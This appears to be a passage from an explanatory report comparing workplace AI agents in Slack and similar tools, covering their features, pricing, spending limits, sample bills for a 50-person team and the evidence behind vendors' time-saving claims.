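| Where it runs | Slack | Slack and Salesforce | ChatGPT and Slack | Teams |
| Whose permissions it uses | Its own accounts in channels; a person's connectors for some requests | Those of the person asking | Each user's or a shared account in ChatGPT; shared accounts in Slack | — |
| Who sees the work | Everyone in the channel | The person asking, unless they share it | The user in ChatGPT; the channel in Slack | The channel |
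| Memory | Notes for each channel and workspace | Preferences and topics for each user | Promised at launch, but OpenAI's guide gives no details | Draws on the channel's conversations and meetings |
| Initiative | Can join discussions unasked and run routines | Scheduled tasks and chosen triggers | Schedules, API triggers and, if the owner allows it, untagged messages | — |
| Approvals | An automatic checker reviews actions; people review code before merging it | The user confirms changes to Salesforce records and shared canvases | Asks before changing connected apps, unless the builder turns this off | — |
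| Choice of model | Administrators set a default; members can usually switch | Slack chooses; Claude by default | The builder chooses | — |
| Availability | Public beta on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans | General release on Slack's Business+ and Enterprise+ plans | General release on ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | Announced for Microsoft 365 Copilot customers |

Nobody appears to have published a test of these four products on the same tasks. Scores for the underlying models would not show which product works best, because an excellent model still gives a poor answer if the software finds the wrong messages or lacks access to the right file. For the same reason, Slackbot and Claude Tag can give different answers even when both run on Claude.

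A company could run a small test of its own by giving each product it is considering 20 questions that employees asked last month and whose answers it has since confirmed. The products should have equivalent access, and the test should include some questions the products ought to refuse, such as Sam's request for the checkout code. The company should also record how long people spend correcting the results, since an answer that arrives in two minutes may take half an hour to check.

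## What the agents cost and what is known of their benefit

Slackbot comes with a Slack plan, so its price depends on how many people a company has. Anthropic charges for Claude Tag's work in channels based on usage. OpenAI sells seats that include some usage and charges credits for more. A company can therefore calculate Slackbot's price in advance, but has to estimate what Claude Tag will cost.

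### Slackbot's price and message limit

The cheapest plan that includes Slackbot by default is Business+, which costs $18 per person per month on monthly billing, according to Salesforce's *Slack Pricing*. The Pro plan costs $8.75. In June, Slack listed annual-billing prices of $15 for Business+ and $7.25 for Pro. Enterprise+ has no public price.

Slack says each person on Business+ can send Slackbot 15 messages a week, with the count resetting on Monday. Enterprise+ has no such limit. Techzine called 15 messages "far too low", reporting that many enterprise users have up to ten conversations with Slackbot a day. It also objected that a three-second search counts the same as a request that takes minutes of computing. Parker Harris agreed at a Salesforce developer conference in April that Slack needed to revisit the limit, but it was still in place in December.

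Harris also said that Slack did not want usage-based pricing, but Slack now sells extra Slackbot use through Salesforce's Flex Credits. Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026) lists 40 credits for a standard action, such as a search, and 200 for an advanced one, such as deep research. Constellation Research's *Salesforce revamps Agentforce pricing with Flex Credits* gave the launch price as $500 per 100,000 credits. At that price, a standard action costs 20 cents and an advanced one costs $1. One message can trigger several actions. Customers also need a connected Salesforce account, so a company that uses only Slack cannot pay to exceed the limit this way.

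### What Claude Tag charges for

Claude Tag has no seat charge of its own, but a company needs a Claude Team or Enterprise plan to use it. A standard Team seat costs $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing, and Anthropic requires at least two seats. Colleagues without seats can still use Claude in channels. On the Enterprise plan, the seat fee does not include usage.

Anthropic measures usage in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. In October, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, and Sonnet 5.5 at half those prices. Channel members can normally switch models, which can change the bill. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag*, an organization can prevent this by restricting which models it allows.

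The table follows Anthropic's *Set a spend limit*.

| Use of Claude | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Work in a channel or group direct message | The organization |
| One-to-one message from someone with a connected Claude account | That person's seat, within its usual limits |
| One-to-one message from someone without one | The organization, for a limited time and amount |
| Reading a channel, deciding whether to reply, and short replies from what Claude already knows | Nobody |

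The last row partly addresses an early complaint about token use. eesel's *Claude Tag pricing (2026)*, from a competing vendor, quotes a Hacker News user who expected Claude Tag to be a "token guzzler" because it would read every message. Law (2026), in *Claude Tag Lands in Slack*, also named token use as the issue to watch. Anthropic does not charge for reading messages, but it does charge when Claude starts a longer piece of work on its own. Anthropic's analytics page shows this spending separately as "Proactive", and a team can stop it by turning off automatic replies.

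### Spending limits

An Owner can set a monthly spending limit for the whole organization, a default limit for every channel and a different limit for any one channel. In June, Anthropic said administrators would get alerts at 75% and 95% of any limit.

Anthropic declines work that would go over a spending limit, and the person who asked for it can request a higher limit from an administrator in Slack. Anthropic also promises never to cut work short silently. If usage reaches the organization's limit during a task, Claude stops and posts that it couldn't finish. The limit counts list prices, so a company with a 20% discount and a $1,000 limit would be cut off when its bill reached $800.

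A Team customer has to buy credit before Claude will work in channels, which limits how much a mistake can cost. An Enterprise customer that pays by invoice has no spending limit until someone sets one. OpenAI's plans differ in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, Business customers lose access to a feature when their included use and credits run out, whereas Enterprise customers on credit billing can keep spending unless an owner sets a limit.

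Companies that tried Claude Tag in the summer may have a poor idea of what it costs. Anthropic's *Claude Tag launch promo for Claude Team and Enterprise* describes a credit of $25,000 for each Enterprise organization and $2,500 for each Team organization with at least ten paid seats. The credit expired on 1 September. The usage page showed work covered by the credit as $0.00, so administrators had to check the list prices on the analytics page to see what the same work would cost later.

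### The bill for a team of 50

Anthropic publishes no guidance on the cost of a task, but its API price list includes a sample one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, the input costs 20 cents and the output 30 cents, for a total of 50 cents. If each task used that many tokens, a team of 50 that gave Claude 1,000 tasks a month in channels, about one per person per working day, would pay $500 a month.

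This calculation assumes that Claude Tag is billed at Anthropic's standard API prices. It leaves out any sandbox charge and the discount for input that Claude reads repeatedly. If 40,000 of the input tokens qualified for that discount, the task would cost about 35 cents.

The token estimate seems reasonable for an ordinary task, judging by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI charges 100 credits per million input tokens and 500 per million output tokens for a workspace agent, so the same task would use 12.5 credits, within the 5 to 25 that OpenAI gives as typical for one run.

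A code change in a large repository could use far more tokens, so the table also shows the bill at ten times as many, or $5 a task. All figures in the table assume monthly billing.

| Arrangement | Fixed charges | Total at 50 cents a task | Total at $5 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slackbot only, on Business+ | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Claude Tag only, on Slack Pro with two Claude seats | $487.50 | $987.50 | $5,487.50 |
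| Both, with two Claude seats | $950 | $1,450 | $5,950 |
| Both, with 50 Claude seats | $2,150 | $2,650 | $7,150 |

The result depends mostly on how many tokens each task uses. A manager can make a fair guess at how many tasks 50 people will hand over, but a difficult bug fix may use ten times as many tokens as a short summary. The choice of model matters less, since moving from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 would halve the usage charge. As a comparison for very heavy use, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gives the average cost of Claude Code to companies as $150 to $250 per developer per month. If all 50 people used Claude Tag that heavily, usage alone would cost $7,500 to $12,500 a month.

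Slackbot's fixed price holds only while people stay within the message limit. Someone with 20 tasks a month, or fewer than five a week, would stay just within it at three messages per task. But use is rarely so even. If ten of the 50 people each sent 50 messages a week, the team would go 350 messages over the limit. At one standard action per message, the extra use would cost $70 a week, or about $300 a month.

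A company with both products pays the $900 for Slack regardless of how much work it gives Claude. It can save a little by sending private summaries and searches to Slackbot. If Slackbot handled half of the 1,000 tasks, the total with two Claude seats would fall from $1,450 to $1,200. Only part of the $900 is for Slackbot. Upgrading this team from Pro adds $462.50 a month, which also pays for AI search, file summaries and more security controls.

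With OpenAI's workspace agents, the 1,000 tasks would use about 12,500 credits. OpenAI's rate card doesn't list a dollar price for credits, but at 4 cents a credit the tasks would cost $500, the same as Claude's usage. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* lists a standard seat at $25 a month, or $1,250 a month for the team. The seat includes some agent use before credits apply.

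These sums are small next to salaries. If an hour of an employee's time costs $60, a 50-cent task costs the same as 30 seconds of work, and a $5 task the same as five minutes. Spending ten minutes checking each of the 1,000 results would cost $10,000, more than any total in the table. Whether the agents save money therefore depends much more on how much time they save than on the price of tokens.

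### Anthropic's 65%

The best-known figure for Claude Tag comes from its launch, when Anthropic announced that its internal version created 65% of its product team's code. TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack’s newest team member* quotes Lydia Hallie of the Claude Code team as saying in an accompanying video that Claude Tag "opens 65%" of Anthropic's product pull requests, which is a different measure.

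These measures can differ widely. A team might open 100 pull requests in a month, 65 from Claude and 35 from people. If Claude's average 20 lines each and the others average 200, Claude has opened 65% of the pull requests but written 16% of the code. If reviewers then accept and merge 40 of Claude's and 33 of the others, Claude's share of merged pull requests would be 55%.

Code created measures volume and can include code that someone later rewrites or deletes. A count of pull requests opened gives a one-word correction the same weight as a new feature and includes proposals that reviewers reject. Merged pull requests would be the most informative of the three, because at least one reviewer has accepted each, but a merged change can still be unnecessary or contain a bug.

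Law calls Anthropic's own use the strongest evidence that the approach works. It is good evidence that Anthropic's staff rely on the tool, but it doesn't show how much more they get done. Some of them would otherwise have written the same code with Claude Code, so Claude Tag only changed where they asked for it. Anthropic's engineers also know the model unusually well and used an internal version, so another company should not expect the same share.

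### Hours saved at Salesforce and Rippling

Salesforce tested the new Slackbot on its own employees before the January launch. TechRepublic reported that more than 53,000 of Salesforce's 80,000 employees tried it and that 80% of those kept using it regularly, which is about 42,000 people, or just over half the company. People often drop a new work tool after trying it once, so this retention rate is the most persuasive of Salesforce's figures, although it comes from the company's own employees.

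Employees also estimated that they saved between two and 20 hours a week. TechRepublic doesn't report how many people answered or how Salesforce asked the question. People find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help, and those who like a tool may be more likely to answer.

The range is also hard to reconcile with the same report's projection that Salesforce's internal use of AI would save 500,000 hours a year. If all 42,000 regular users saved two hours a week, the total would be more than four million hours a year. Spread across those users, the projected saving is about 14 minutes each a week. Salesforce may have calculated the two figures on different bases, but a buyer should not multiply "two to 20 hours" by its own headcount.

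Beast Industries, a pilot customer, reported saving at least 90 minutes per employee per day. When OpenAI launched its workspace agents, it quoted a Rippling executive who made a comparable claim about Rippling's deal-research agent, which posts briefs for the sales team. The executive said the agent now does in the background what "used to take reps 5-6 hours a week".

The Rippling figure is narrower than Salesforce's and easier to interpret because it covers one repeated job. But it describes how long the job used to take, not how much time people save now. Sales staff still have to read the briefs and correct mistakes, and someone has to maintain the agent. The agent also runs on every deal, so it may write briefs that nobody would have thought worth an hour's work.

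### What the time savings leave out

In August, Anthropic published a more detailed account of how its employees use Claude Tag, including a case in which Claude's first answer was incomplete. Steph Soderborg, who works in product strategy and operations, asked Claude to collect every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. After about 50 minutes, Claude posted 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones. When she asked it to check its work, it found 15 more.

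If those 15 were all separate issues, the first list omitted at least 29% of the total. It would have looked complete to a colleague who didn't ask for a second pass, and nobody knows whether the second pass found everything. Soderborg estimates that the job would have taken at least a week by hand, or would never have been done. If it would never have been done, Claude saved no time, though it may have produced something useful.

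The same article reports that Claude cut the turnaround for legal review of marketing material from a day or longer to 30 minutes per item. Turnaround includes the time a document waits in a queue, so the drop could reflect shorter waits more than less legal work. Anthropic doesn't report how many problems Claude missed that a lawyer would have caught. It warns that these are individual employees' experiences and that results vary.

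None of these accounts has a comparison group. Salesforce did not report how much time similar employees saved over the same months with ordinary search, and Anthropic did not give the same assignment to a second team without Claude.

No independent study of the time saved by Claude Tag, Slackbot or OpenAI's workspace agents appears to have come out by early December 2026. The published complaints are mostly about price and message limits, and they don't measure the quality of the agents' work.

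A company with enough similar teams could get better evidence by running its own trial. It could give the agent to a randomly chosen half of the teams for two months, then compare how much work each group finished, how many hours people spent doing and checking it, and how many errors were found afterwards. Ten support teams that handle the same kinds of ticket would suit such a trial, but the work of a legal department and an engineering team would be too different to compare.
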